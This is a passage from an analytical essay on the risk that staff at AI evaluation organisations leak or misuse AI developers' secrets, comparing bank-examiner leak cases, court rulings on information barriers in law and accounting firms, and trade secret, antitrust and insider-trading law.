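Goldman Sachs advised smaller banks on their dealings with regulators. In 2014 it hired Rohit Bansal, who had worked for the Federal Reserve for about eight years, according to an AFP report in Business Standard. The Fed alleged that Joseph Jiampietro, a managing director at Goldman, asked Bansal for confidential supervisory information while Bansal was still interviewing. Jiampietro knew the rules, having been a senior adviser at another bank regulator, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. American Banker reports that he had also signed at least one client's engagement letter acknowledging that Goldman couldn't receive such information without permission.

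Goldman assigned Bansal to a client that he had supervised at the Fed, even though the Fed had told him not to work with that bank until early 2015. He also met about 20 times with Jason Gross, a former colleague who still worked at the New York Fed and allegedly gave him about 35 confidential documents.

Goldman used confidential supervisory information in presentations to current and prospective clients, according to the Fed. ThinkAdvisor's *Goldman Fined $36M for Using Secret Fed Data to Score Deals* (2016) quotes the Fed's complaint that this gave Goldman a competitive advantage in pursuing one bank's business. Of the three cases, this is the closest to what AI companies fear, because an inspector's knowledge of one company helped another commercially.

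The Goldman leak was also the quickest to come out. Protess (2016) reports that Goldman's own investigators found leaked documents on Jiampietro's desk. Goldman told the Fed and dismissed both Jiampietro and Bansal, and Fortune's *Goldman fires staff for leaking confidential N.Y. Fed information* (2014) reported the dismissals that November. Bansal had been at the bank for only a few months.

Goldman paid New York State's regulator $50 million in October 2015, admitted that it had failed to supervise an employee, and accepted a three-year bar on some advisory work in the state. The next month, Gross and Bansal pleaded guilty to theft of government property (Fortune, 2016), a single misdemeanor for each (Law360). In August 2016 the Fed fined Goldman another $36.3 million and ordered it to improve its controls (Markets Media, *Fed Hits Goldman with $36.3 Million Fine for Unauthorized Use*).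 The Fed permanently barred Bansal from banking and sought the same ban, plus a fine, for Jiampietro, whose lawyer disputed the allegations.

The two payments come to $86.3 million, almost four times what Goldman paid over its analysts' huddles. The Fed's fine is also less open to legal challenge than the KPMG convictions were. Someone charged today with stealing government property in this way could try the argument that succeeded in *Blaszczak*. The Fed only had to show that Goldman had used confidential supervisory information without permission, whether or not the documents were property.

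### PwC Australia's tax clients

PwC is one of the four largest accounting firms. In 2013 the Australian Treasury invited Peter Collins, who later became PwC's head of international tax in Australia, into a small group that gave confidential advice on new laws against tax avoidance by multinationals. Governments consult people like Collins because they know which loopholes companies will try next, but these people also earn their living by advising those companies.

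Collins and three other PwC partners signed confidentiality undertakings that December, according to PwC Australia's account of the affair. Before signing, Collins forwarded the Treasury's email with the blank form to Tom Seymour, who led the firm's tax practice. The Irish Times' *Former PwC partner banned for two years in Australia for leaking information* (2023) reports that Collins signed further agreements in 2016 and 2018.

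The promises had little effect. According to the Parliament of Australia's Senate committee report *PwC: A calculated breach of trust*, Collins received details of the planned laws from 2013 to 2016. He shared them with colleagues in Australia and overseas, some of whom told clients or potential clients. The Tax Practitioners Board (2023), which regulates Australian tax advisers, found that people inside PwC, including tax partners, understood that the firm would use the information to attract new clients. With it, they could offer multinationals ways around a law that the public hadn't yet seen.

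Nobody in the group exposed the leak. By 2016 the Australian Taxation Office had noticed that multinationals were rearranging their affairs suspiciously fast to escape one of the new laws. It obtained internal PwC emails and referred the matter to the Tax Practitioners Board in 2020. Collins left PwC in October 2022, and the board made its finding a month later, according to *PwC leak leads to grumpy government warning to tax advisors*. The public learned about it in January 2023, more than nine years after Collins signed his first undertaking.

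The official penalties were light at first. The board banned Collins from registering as a tax agent for two years and, as IFC Review reports, ordered PwC to train staff on conflicts of interest. Then, on 2 May 2023, the board gave Parliament the internal emails. Steven Kennedy, the head of the Treasury, wrote in *Referral to the Australian Federal Police of the PwC-Collins matter* that the emails revealed how many people at PwC had known. The police opened a criminal investigation on 24 May, according to International Tax Review's *Former PwC Australia partner faces criminal investigation over tax leaks*.

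The commercial damage was far greater. Seymour, by then PwC Australia's chief executive, stepped down that month, and the firm sold its government consulting business for one Australian dollar. An accounting firm can survive such losses because it has other clients, but they might ruin an evaluator that only tests AI models.

The government also warned that it might exclude the whole consulting sector from its discussions of tax policy. That would have punished advisers who had kept their promises and left the Treasury with worse advice. AI companies could likewise shut out all evaluators after a leak by one, and some might welcome a reason to do so.

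### Old colleagues and second jobs

In the two American cases, confidential information got out because people changed jobs. Sweet took documents to his new job. Holder and Bansal each relied on a friend or former colleague who still worked at their old employer, and Wada hoped to follow Holder to her new one. Collins could misuse information without changing jobs because he was advising the Treasury and selling tax advice at the same time.

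Nobody had to break into anything, and everyone involved was under some duty of secrecy. Restricting access to files would have reduced what Gross or Wada could pass on, but not what Sweet had learned through his own work. The recipients mattered at least as much as the leakers. Whittle, for example, came to Sweet's door and asked for the list. An evaluator can train its staff to resist questions, as METR does, but Sweet's own reluctance lasted less than a week once he worked for the people asking.

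AI evaluators work in a much smaller social world than bank examiners do. SE Gyges quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre, Constellation, which also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges argues that accountants' independence rules would disqualify METR, since they would generally treat an auditor who had lived with or dated the client's staff as conflicted. These ties could also threaten secrecy, because a METR researcher who wanted to know what a competitor was doing, or a developer who wanted to know what METR had seen, might only have to ask a friend. METR deserves credit for disclosing the ties, and they aren't evidence that anybody has misused them.

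The people in all three cases knew they were breaking a rule, so the cases provide very little evidence about someone like Maya, who uses a secret without noticing.

### Only the leaks that somebody found

The known cases don't establish that most leaks happen through job changes. Investigators look hard at people who have just changed employers, and they are less likely to notice a leak between two old friends who both stay in their jobs.

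The known cases were also unusually easy to prove. Wada left a voicemail and sent text messages. Goldman's investigators found papers on a desk, and PwC's partners discussed their plans by email. If Gross had told Bansal over dinner what the Fed thought of a bank, Goldman might never have found out.

Discovery also often depended on people at the organisations that benefited reporting the leak. KPMG's partner and Goldman's investigators could have kept quiet, and the PCAOB and the New York Fed don't appear to have caught their own leaks. In Australia, the tax office detected the leak from the behaviour of PwC's clients, because companies have to report their tax arrangements to the government. AI companies don't have to report why they changed a training method, so an evaluator's leak would probably stay hidden unless someone at the company that gained from it came forward.

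### The case for trusting examiners

The best argument on the other side is that there have been so few scandals among bank examiners. The United States has had federal bank examiners since the 1860s and now employs several thousand. They move between banks during their careers, and regulators compare competitors, for example in the annual stress tests. Bankers often complain about examiners but rarely accuse them of giving one bank's secrets to another.

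Even if most leaks stay hidden, they could be rare enough for the profession to be fairly trustworthy. Suppose, for illustration, that 5,000 examiners worked in each of the past 20 years, which makes 100,000 years of work, and that the public learned of five leaks in that time. If only one leak in 50 became public, there would have been 250 leaks, or one for every 400 years of work. At that rate, an evaluator with 30 staff would have one leak about every 13 years.

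AI evaluators could easily leak more often than bank examiners do. Examiners risk prison and the loss of a secure government career if they leak. Much of what they know is also hard for a competitor to use, since a bank can't copy another bank's bad loans, whereas an AI developer can copy a training method from a one-sentence description. And an examiner who wants to help a bank can more simply go easy on it. Hill acknowledges that critics have often accused bank supervisors of getting too close to the banks they oversee. The absence of leaks is therefore better evidence that examiners keep banks' secrets than that they judge banks well.

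## When do courts accept a barrier inside a law firm?

Judges often have to decide whether to trust an information barrier before anything has leaked. The question arises when a law or accounting firm holds one client's secrets and wants to work for that client's opponent. The client asks a court to stop the firm, and the firm replies that it has separated the people who know the secrets from those doing the new work. Law firms call this screening, which means excluding a lawyer from a matter and its files because of what the lawyer learned from another client.

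### Prince Jefri and KPMG

The leading English case, *Prince Jefri Bolkiah v. K.P.M.G (A Firm)* (1998), is about accountants. KPMG had audited the Brunei Investment Agency, which manages the country's reserves, since 1983. Prince Jefri, the Sultan's youngest brother, chaired the agency for many years. From 1996 to 1998 KPMG also worked for the prince himself, mainly on a large lawsuit. According to the House of Lords' judgment, 168 KPMG staff worked for him and the firm earned about £4.6 million. The staff learned what he owned, where it was and which companies he used to hold it.

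The prince then fell out of favour. In July 1998, less than two months after KPMG stopped working for him, the agency asked the firm to trace money that had left its funds, some of it apparently for the prince's benefit. In effect, it wanted KPMG to look for assets that other KPMG staff already knew how to find. KPMG accepted the job without telling the prince.

KPMG did build a barrier, which kept anyone with confidential information about the prince off the new team. Eleven of the team's 50 or so members had done some work for him, but KPMG said they had learned nothing confidential. The team had its own file servers and worked mostly in Brunei. In London it used a restricted room in a different building from the forensic accounting department. KPMG had deleted its electronic files on the prince's lawsuit, and its solicitors held the paper ones. The solicitors also interviewed the new team,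 whose members swore that they had none of the prince's confidential information. Of the people who had worked for the prince, 146 confirmed that they hadn't discussed confidential matters outside their team. The solicitors couldn't trace another 23, who had left the firm.

A judge ordered KPMG off the investigation that September. The Court of Appeal sided with KPMG, and then the House of Lords, Britain's highest court at the time, sided with the prince. Lord Millett gave the main reasons, which run roughly as follows:

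1. A firm that receives a client's secrets must keep them, and taking reasonable care isn't enough. The duty covers accidental disclosure as well as deliberate leaks, and it continues after the job ends.
2. The former client has to show that the firm holds his confidential information, that he hasn't consented to its disclosure, and that it may be relevant to work for somebody whose interests are or may be opposed to his.
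3. The firm then has to show that there is no risk of the information reaching the people who do the new work.
4. The risk must be real, "and not merely fanciful or theoretical". But a real risk need not be substantial, as *Conflicts of Duty with former Client* records.
5. Information moves around inside a firm unless the firm takes special measures. A barrier can be good enough, but an effective one needs to be an established part of the firm, not something it sets up for one job and supports with sworn statements from the staff involved.

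KPMG had argued for a more forgiving test, in which the court would weigh a small risk of a leak against the harm to the firm and its new client. Lord Hope answered that KPMG could choose whether to take the new client, while the former client would suffer from any leak and might never be able to prove how it happened. This is a good reason to put the burden on the firm, and it applies just as well to AI evaluators, whose leaks would be at least as hard to trace.

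KPMG lost on the fifth premise. CMS Law-Now's *House of Lords rule on the inadequacy of Chinese Walls* (1999) notes that the firm had much experience with barriers and constantly reminded staff about confidentiality. But it had built this one inside a single department of just over 100 people who were used to working together. Membership of both teams also changed over time, so a person might join from one project and return to another. Lord Millett thought this made unwitting disclosure very hard to prevent.

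The ruling alarmed accountants. Accountancy Age's *Big Five* (1999) reported that it called for physically separate departments, even where staff ate. One City lawyer told Accountancy Age that barriers within a single department would be very difficult. An AI evaluator with 30 staff is less than a third the size of KPMG's forensic department.

### Barriers built for one case

Three months later another English judge read the fifth premise less strictly. A group of 659 investors in the Lloyd's insurance market were suing their auditors, Pannell Kerr Forster. They had hired a second accounting firm, Robson Rhodes, to help them, and had told it about the weaknesses in their case. Robson Rhodes then announced that it was merging with Pannell Kerr Forster.

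Mr Justice Laddie (1999), in *Young and Irby v. Rhodes and Attwood*, agreed that established barriers are more likely to work than improvised ones. But he thought the crucial question was "will the barriers work?", regardless of when the firm had built them. He let the merger go ahead on strict conditions. Until the lawsuits ended, the three people at Robson Rhodes who knew the investors' secrets couldn't work in the same premises as anybody involved on the other side or have any professional contact with them, though they could still meet socially, such as at a Christmas party.

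Laddie didn't require the investors to describe how a leak might happen, because nobody can predict how people will make mistakes. His order also let the investors send an independent specialist to check that Robson Rhodes had deleted its electronic files. The specialist's check is much better evidence than the sworn statements KPMG relied on, because the worried client chose the specialist.

*Koch Shipping v Richards Butler* (2002) went further in the firm's favour. Lloyd's Maritime Law Newsletter's *Koch Shipping v Richards Butler* explains that a solicitor, Jane Peaston, had handled Koch's side of an arbitration against some shipowners. She then moved to Richards Butler, which represented the shipowners in the same arbitration. She accepted that she knew relevant secrets, and agreed not to discuss the case or communicate with the colleagues handling it. But she refused to promise to work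 away from Richards Butler's offices, according to Litigation Letter's *Duty on changing firms*.

Law Gazette's *Richards Butler victory as court sinks conflict ruling* reported that the first judge told Richards Butler to accept further undertakings or give up the case. The Court of Appeal reversed that decision because it saw no real risk that Peaston would accidentally disclose confidential information. One appeal judge warned that in the heat of litigation a court can come to believe in a fanciful risk, and *Koch Shipping Inc v Richards Butler (a Firm)* quotes his call for "a robust view". The warning is sensible because opponents have a tactical reason to exaggerate. An AI company that disliked a tough evaluator could likewise exaggerate the risk to its secrets.

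In *Marks and Spencer v Freshfields* (2004), the court rejected an information barrier at Freshfields, one of London's largest law firms. Freshfields had advised the retailer Marks & Spencer for years, then agreed to act for Philip Green, who wanted to take the company over. Law Gazette reported that the firm had advised on arrangements for Per Una, a successful clothing line, and that it offered the court undertakings as well as the barrier. The judge couldn't see how a barrier could be effective, even at a firm that size, when so many people there knew Marks & Spencer's secrets.

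The Court of Appeal refused to hear Freshfields' appeal and remarked that an adequate system for spotting conflicts would have alerted the firm to this one (*Marks and Spencer Group Plc and Another v Freshfields Bruckhaus Deringer*). Three years later, a disciplinary tribunal fined the partner responsible, Barry O'Brien, a total of £9,000 (*Freshfields partner gets whacked 140000 over conflict of duties to concurrent clients*, 2007).

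In these four cases, the number of people who knew the secrets predicts the result better than the quality of the barrier does. Only one lawyer knew them in *Koch* and three accountants at Robson Rhodes, and both firms could carry on. KPMG had 168 people to account for and Freshfields had a great many, and both lost. But Freshfields also had a conflict that no barrier could solve, because Marks & Spencer was still its client and the firm therefore owed loyalty to both sides of a likely fight.

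### Canada's stricter starting point

The lawyer in *MacDonald Estate v. Martin* (1990) also changed sides. As a junior lawyer, she had helped represent Martin in a lawsuit and had heard many of his confidences. She later joined the firm on the other side, and the Supreme Court of Canada removed that firm from the case.

The court asked whether the lawyer had received relevant confidential information from the client, and whether there was a risk that somebody would use it against the client. It rejected an older English test based on whether harm was probable. Misuse of confidential information is usually impossible to prove, so the majority wanted a test that would satisfy a reasonably informed member of the public that no misuse would occur.

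Under that test, the lawyer who knows the secrets can never act against the former client. The court also assumes that the lawyer shares confidences with colleagues, unless the firm has "clear and convincing evidence" that it took all reasonable measures to prevent this. Sworn promises, which were most of what Martin's opponents had to offer, aren't enough because outsiders can't easily check them.

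Lord Millett borrowed this wording in the *Bolkiah* case but changed "all reasonable" measures to "effective" ones. The change matters to small organisations, because an evaluator with 30 staff and one office might take every reasonable measure and still not have an effective barrier.

Three of the seven Canadian judges would have allowed no barrier in a case like Martin's. They thought the public would rightly doubt any restriction on lawyers who meet often and have many chances to talk privately. The studies of banks and auditors suggest that this worry is reasonable. But a rule that strict would also forbid some barriers that work, and clients would lose lawyers who had done nothing wrong.

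### Screening in the United States

American states traditionally disqualified the whole firm when one of its lawyers had a conflict. In 2009 the American Bar Association (ABA), whose model rules many states copy, changed Model Rule 1.10 to let a firm screen a lawyer who arrives from another firm with a former client's secrets. The firm has to screen the lawyer promptly and give them no part of the fee from the case, though they can still draw their normal salary. The firm doesn't need the former client's consent, but it must tell the client in writing how the screen works, answer the client's questions and certify its compliance when asked.

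The ABA's ethics committee asked states that already allowed screening how well it worked, and reported that properly established screens protect confidentiality. This is mildly encouraging, but the states would mostly have heard about leaks that somebody noticed. The clean record of AI evaluators has the same weakness.

Under Model Rule 1.11, a lawyer who has left government can't work on a matter that they handled personally and substantially as an official unless the agency consents. Their new firm can still take the matter if it screens them, gives them no share of the fee and notifies the agency. The rule also bars the lawyer from acting against a person or company if they learned confidential government information that they could use to do it serious harm. Screens are allowed here mainly because fewer good lawyers would work for the government if every later employer risked having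 to give up cases because of them. The UK AI Security Institute would have the same difficulty recruiting if AI companies couldn't hire its former staff.

California didn't adopt the ABA's 2009 change, so its judges had to decide whether to accept screens when lawyers moved between private firms. In *Kirk v. The First American Title Insurance Company*, published on FindLaw, a 17-minute conversation was enough to create a conflict. The conversation took place in 2007, when lawyers suing First American, an insurer, talked to Gary Cohen about hiring him as a consultant and told him their theories and what they thought the cases were worth. He turned the job down. In January 2009 he joined the law firm Sonnenschein in San Francisco, and a month later First American's lawyers moved to the firm's offices in Los Angeles and St. Louis.

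Sonnenschein set up a screen on the day the other side objected, two days after First American's lawyers arrived. The firm barred Cohen from the cases and their files, banned colleagues from discussing them with him, and threatened to discipline anyone who broke the rules. The trial judge disqualified the whole firm anyway. The judge was troubled that Cohen had spent 3.35 hours on a different First American case and had at first forgotten about it.

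In 2010 the appeal court reversed the decision. It kept the presumption that Cohen's knowledge had spread to his colleagues, but held that a firm can rebut it with evidence of an effective screen. The screen must go up as soon as the conflict appears, and it must consist of measures that prevent a leak. Declarations that nobody has talked aren't enough. The court also said judges should consider physical separation, locked or coded files, and whether the screened lawyer supervises the people on the case or works for them. Cohen had left Sonnenschein by then, so the trial judge had to decide whether he had actually passed anything on.

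FindLaw's copy of the opinion also contains an important exception. If a lawyer worked for one side and then joins the firm on the other side of the same case, no screen is enough. California's later Rule 1.10 allows screening only if the lawyer didn't substantially participate in the same or a closely related matter, according to the Bar Association of San Francisco. A lawyer in Jane Peaston's position would therefore get different answers in different places:

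| Where the lawyer changes sides | Can the new firm keep the case? |
|---|---|
| England, after *Koch* | Yes, if the court sees no real risk of a slip |
| Canada, after *MacDonald Estate* | Only with clear and convincing evidence of a barrier; three judges would have said never |
| States that follow ABA Model Rule 1.10 | Yes, with a prompt screen, no share of the fee and written notice |
| California | No |

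These courts disagree about whether colleagues of a lawyer who knows the secrets may work on the case, but they all bar that lawyer from it. None would let Peaston herself work for the shipowners in that arbitration, however honest she was.

### Using a secret without meaning to

American courts have thought carefully about lawyers' memory because lawsuits between competitors force each side to reveal secrets to the other's lawyers. A judge can order those lawyers to use the secrets only for the lawsuit. But some of them also advise their client on its business, and they may not be able to keep what they remember from influencing that advice, even if they try.

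In *FTC v. Exxon Corp.* (1980), a federal appeals court in Washington observed that it is "very difficult for the human mind to compartmentalize and selectively suppress information once learned". This is the judges' observation rather than an experimental result, but it fits most people's experience of their own memories. Maya had the same difficulty when she asked Company B about its grading scheme without realising that the idea came from Company A.

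In *U.S. Steel Corp. v. United States* (1984), the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears most patent cases, ruled that courts should not bar lawyers from seeing a competitor's secrets just because they are on a company's staff. It told judges to look at what each lawyer does, and in particular at whether they take part in "competitive decisionmaking". A lawyer does so if they advise on or join in decisions, such as pricing or product design, that the client makes in light of similar information about a competitor. A lawyer who only argues cases in court poses much less risk than one who also helps to design products, even if they have the same employer and job title.

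Judge Linn applied the test to patents in *In re Deutsche Bank* (2010). Island was suing Deutsche Bank over patents on automatically moving customers' deposits between accounts, and had 19 related applications pending, at least 15 of them unpublished. Its lead trial lawyer, Charles Macedo, also handled patent applications for it. Deutsche Bank worried that he would read about its unreleased technology during the lawsuit and then, perhaps unintentionally, word Island's applications to cover it. The bank wanted to bar any lawyer who saw documents describing such technology from working on related patents during the lawsuit and for a limited time afterwards. A lower court exempted Macedo from the bar.

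The Federal Circuit sent the question back with a more precise test. The side that wants a patent bar must show that the kind of information that triggers it, the activities and subject it covers, and its length all reasonably match the risk. Financial data normally wouldn't justify a bar, but details of a new invention might. A lawyer who wants an exemption must show that their patent work is unlikely to involve competitive decision-making on the same subject, and that losing them would hurt their client more than an accidental misuse would hurt the other side. Lawyers who just file paperwork or assign staff would probably get an exemption, but those who write applications or decide which inventions to protect probably wouldn't.

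Linn admitted that the balance is hard to strike, because the experience that makes a lawyer valuable often creates the risk. The experience that makes an evaluator valuable often creates a similar risk.

This test is a better guide to Maya's case than the screening rules, because it restricts what a person does with their knowledge and not just whom they talk to. Once she had read A's training records, the test would bar her for a time from advising A's competitors on training. She could still test whether B's model helps people make biological weapons, as long as she only reported the result. The distinction between testing and advising would be less clear if she also told B how to improve the result, which evaluators often do.

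### Testing an evaluator under *Bolkiah*

Suppose Maya's employer has 30 staff. Six worked at Company A in January, and six are due to start at Company B in April. Maya and a colleague, Tom, are on both teams. Company A finds out in March and asks an English court to stop the work at Company B.

A can easily show that the evaluator holds A's secrets. A can also show that those secrets may be relevant if B wants help with cheating during training, but would struggle to show this if B only wanted a virology test.

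A's weakest argument is that its interests are adverse to B's. KPMG was investigating its former client, the shipowners were fighting Koch and Philip Green was trying to buy Marks & Spencer, whereas B only competes with A. A judge might also find that A consented to the arrangement by hiring an evaluator it knew worked for competitors. Mondaq's *Chinese Walls of the Mind* discusses a similar rule for estate agents and stockbrokers. People who hire them know they also act for competing clients, so the law implies permission for this, along with a duty to keep each client's secrets. Under such a rule, the evaluator could work for B but couldn't use anything it learned at A.

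If A gets past this point, the evaluator has to prove there is no real risk. It can't do that while Maya and Tom are on both teams. KPMG could argue that its 11 overlapping staff had learned nothing confidential, but Maya has read the training records. The evaluator would have to take both off the work at B, replace them with two people who have never worked at A, and keep the whole team at B apart from anyone who has worked at A.

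These facts would probably matter most to the judge:

| Question | More likely to satisfy a court | Less likely to satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| Who is on each team? | A few named people, with nobody in common | Staff who rotate between companies |
| When did the barrier start? | Before the visit to A, as part of normal practice | After A complained |
| Where do the teams work? | In separate premises, with no professional contact | In one office, with shared meetings and lunches |
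| Who supervises them? | A different manager for each team | One research director who sees both companies' secrets |
| How can A check? | Access logs and an inspector whom A trusts | Sworn statements from the staff |
| What did A know? | Written notice and a chance to object | Nothing until it read the news |

METR's codenames and confidentiality levels would help it here because they are standing controls that it didn't create for one dispute. Its small size would hurt it, because an evaluator with 30 staff might not have six suitable people left after setting aside managers and everyone who had worked at A.

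A judge might still accept less than complete separation. The Supreme Court of California considered a legal organisation in Los Angeles that had divided itself into separate units so that it could represent people with conflicting interests. A lower court had disqualified the organisation because the screens between its units had eroded, though the court found no improper disclosure. In 2008 the Supreme Court held that the lower court had applied the wrong standard and told it to reconsider. Californian courts also let expert-witness firms screen their staff from one another, and the work of those firms is closer to an evaluator's than most legal practice is.

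### Consent, discipline and missing evidence

Company A could avoid most of this uncertainty by agreeing in advance to the evaluator's work for B. Under the American rules, a firm generally does not need a screen if every affected client gives informed consent in writing, though the North Carolina State Bar's *Imputation of Conflicts of Interest* warns that some risks are too severe for consent to cure. Informed consent is awkward for evaluators because A would want to know which competitor Maya will visit and what she will do there, and B may consider both facts confidential.

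Evaluators also aren't lawyers. In *Prince Jefri v KPMG* (1998), the House of Lords held KPMG to a solicitor's standard because its work for the prince was so much like a solicitor's. The court noted that the law treats ordinary auditors differently, although they too must keep each client's secrets. A judge might see an evaluator as closer to an auditor. Company A might do better to sue over its trade secrets, which would involve different law and remedies.

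The comparison also makes evaluators look more trustworthy than they should in one respect. The judges in *Kirk* trusted screens partly because a lawyer who betrays a client risks ruining their career. Nobody licenses AI evaluators, so nobody can take away Maya's right to practise.

Finally, courts judge the risk of a leak, and no court in these cases found that a secret had reached the other side. KPMG's barrier might have held, and Jane Peaston might have accidentally revealed something at Richards Butler. The rulings are good evidence of what persuades a judge, but they don't show how often screened lawyers leak secrets.

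## What law would apply if an AI evaluator leaked or used a secret?

The judges in the screening cases intervened before anything had leaked. Once a secret has leaked, the law that applies depends mostly on what someone did with it.

Suppose Tom, Maya's colleague at the invented evaluator, spends November inside Company A, which is publicly traded. He learns that A has postponed its next model from January to April, and that a new training method works even though most of A's engineers expected it to fail. Tom has agreed to keep A's information confidential and to use it only for his work there. He could break that agreement by telling a competitor, trading shares, betting on a prediction market or warning the public.

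### Telling a competitor

If Tom tells Company B about the method, A's simplest claim is for breach of contract. A has to show that the agreement covered the method, that Tom disclosed it without permission and that A lost something as a result. It doesn't have to show that he meant harm. But an evaluator with 30 staff can't pay for months of lost advantage at a leading AI company, and A can't bring this claim against B, which never signed the agreement.

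Trade secret law can apply to B. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, information is a trade secret if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it is valuable because competitors don't know it and can't readily discover it by proper means. The method would almost certainly qualify. The delay might qualify too, but only until A announces it or the public notices that January has passed without a launch.

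A also has to prove misappropriation. Tom is liable if he discloses the method when he knows, or has reason to know, that he owes A a duty of secrecy. B is liable if it uses the method when it knows, or has reason to know, that it came from someone who owed that duty. If Tom says "A does it this way", B can hardly claim ignorance. If he only asks a suggestive question, as Maya did, B may have done nothing wrong until A's lawyers tell it where the idea came from, and by then it may have trained a model with the method.

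The evaluator's barrier could affect A's case. B might argue that A didn't take reasonable measures to keep the method secret if A showed it to an evaluator that A knew moved staff freely between competitors. A signed confidentiality agreement would probably defeat this argument, but A would be safer if it had also asked about the barrier.

The hardest part is proving that B copied anything. The act allows a company to use an idea it developed independently. A can easily prove that Tom saw the method in November, but the evidence of what B did next is in B's own records. A needs a plausible case before a judge will order B to hand over those records.

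Waymo, the self-driving car company owned by Google's parent, got its evidence against Uber partly by luck. In December 2016, a supplier accidentally copied a Waymo employee into an email with a drawing of a circuit board made for Uber that closely resembled Waymo's own. Waymo alleged that an engineer, Anthony Levandowski, had downloaded about 14,000 files before he left to start a company that Uber bought. Uber settled in 2018 for shares then worth about $245 million. Tom could pass on a training method in one sentence, without a drawing or file download that could later serve as evidence.

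An English case decided in 1967 was much like Maya's. An inventor named Seager described a carpet grip to Copydex, a manufacturer, while they were negotiating over a different one. The talks failed, and Copydex later developed a very similar grip and used a name he had mentioned. The Court of Appeal accepted that Copydex's staff honestly thought the idea was their own, but still held the company liable. Copydex had to pay what the information was worth. An English court could likewise hold Maya's employer liable even if she sincerely believed the question about the grading scheme was hers.

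If A wins in an American court, it can recover its losses and any further profit B made from the secret. The court can triple the award if the misappropriation was wilful and malicious. It can also order B to stop using the method, but under the federal act it can't stop Tom from taking a job at B merely because of what he knows.

### When an evaluator could break antitrust law

A leak to B hurts A. But A and B might both want to exchange information, which could hurt their customers instead. Antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to limit competition, even if they communicate through a third party.

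For example, A might tell Tom that it is willing to wait until June if B also waits, and Tom might bring back B's answer. American lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke conspiracy. The evaluator is the hub, and whoever brings the case has to prove that the companies reached an agreement with each other through it. If Tom only gossips about A's delay, A and B have no agreement, and A has to rely on contract and trade secret law.

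Companies can also face legal claims for exchanging information, even if they don't agree on what to do with it. In *Todd v. Exxon* (2001), a federal appeals court let an employee pursue a claim against oil companies that had shared detailed pay data, partly through a consultant. Judges worry most about exchanges when the information is recent, identifies individual companies and isn't available to the public. A launch date would meet all three conditions.

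US antitrust agencies had guidance, withdrawn in 2023, on when companies could share prices and costs through a survey. The agencies normally wouldn't challenge a survey if a third party ran it, the data was more than three months old, and each figure combined data from at least five companies, with none contributing more than a quarter. METR's Frontier Risk Report covered only four companies, so it would have fallen short of the five-company minimum. But it dealt with safety instead of prices, and each company could remove its own secrets before the others read it, so an antitrust challenge to it would be strange.

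European law can also punish the go-between. AC-Treuhand, a Swiss consultancy, organised meetings and handled data for cartels of chemical manufacturers. It sold no chemicals, but the European Commission fined it €348,000, and the EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2015. An evaluator that knowingly helped AI companies coordinate their launches could face a similar fine.

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers filed an antitrust suit against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). They claim that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development, the Associated Press reported. No court appears to have ruled on the claim as of early December.

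On that description, the claim looks weak. Executives can say similar things in public without having agreed on anything, and American law generally protects companies that jointly ask the government for new rules. The case would be much stronger if someone had passed private messages about release dates between the defendants. An evaluator with staff at several of them would be an obvious witness to question.

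### Trading shares

Tom could also keep the secret from B and make money from it himself. He expects A's share price to fall when A announces the delay, so he buys put options, which pay off if the price falls.

This is illegal only if the information is material, which depends on both the company and the secret. Investors in a company that sells little besides access to its models would probably care a lot about a three-month delay. Investors in Google's parent, which earns most of its money from advertising, might care much less. The training method is harder to judge because a good method may take a year to affect profits.

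The usual insider-trading case involves a company's own executives, who owe a duty to its shareholders. Tom owes no such duty unless a court treats him as a temporary insider, as courts sometimes do with a company's lawyers and accountants. The misappropriation theory covers him either way, because under that theory the fraud is against the source of the information.

The Supreme Court adopted that theory in *United States v. O'Hagan* (1997). O'Hagan was a partner in a law firm whose client planned to buy the food company Pillsbury. He bought Pillsbury shares and options before the announcement and made more than $4.3 million. He owed no duty to Pillsbury's shareholders, but he had deceived his firm and its client by secretly using their information. The Court added that he wouldn't have deceived them if he had told them he planned to trade. Tom could avoid this charge by telling A his plan,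 but A would presumably take away his pass.

The SEC's Rule 10b5-2 helps establish the duty by listing situations in which a person owes such a duty. The first is whenever someone agrees to keep information confidential. The businessman Mark Cuban challenged this after the SEC accused him of selling shares because of a confidential phone call. The trial judge agreed with him in 2009 that a promise to keep information confidential isn't a promise not to trade. An appeals court revived the case without settling that question, and a jury cleared Cuban in 2013.

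Cuban's argument wouldn't help Tom much, because Tom also promised to use A's information only for his work there. OpenAI's published contracts contain a similar promise. If an evaluator's agreement mentioned only disclosure, its staff could more easily make that argument.

Tom might instead buy shares in B, expecting B to gain customers from A's delay. The SEC won a case of this kind in 2024 against Matthew Panuwat, who worked at the drug company Medivation. He learned that Pfizer was about to buy Medivation and within minutes bought options in Incyte, a similar company whose shares then rose. Medivation's policy expressly covered trading in other companies' securities.

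#### Which AI companies have public shares

These questions became more pressing on 19 November 2026, when Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq (Scripps News, *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO*, 2026). The company raised $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026) and set aside up to 20 per cent of the offering for ordinary investors (Revell, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, 2026). With the company valued at $1.5 trillion, news that moved the share price by 1 per cent would change the value of shareholders' stock by $15 billion. METR had six people with nearly full access to Anthropic's internal systems on the day trading began.

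OpenAI is behind Anthropic in this process. In June it filed confidential paperwork for a listing (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Files Confidential SEC Paperwork for IPO*, 2026), but it hadn't settled on the timing (Barmann, *OpenAI Has Filed For an IPO*, 2026). Its shares apparently don't trade on an exchange yet. Investors can also buy SpaceXAI indirectly, because SpaceX went public in June (CBS News).

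An evaluator at OpenAI still can't safely trade on what it learns. The SEC's main anti-fraud rule covers private share sales as well as exchange trading, and private sales can be large. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported in April that some private markets valued Anthropic at up to $1 trillion, seven months before the company listed.

#### Why a listed company can still show secrets to evaluators

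Regulation FD ("fair disclosure") bars a public company from giving material information to favoured investors before everyone else. A company that intentionally gives them such information must release it to the public at the same time. If the rule covered disclosures to evaluators, Anthropic would have to announce every delay it told METR's staff about, so it would probably tell them very little.

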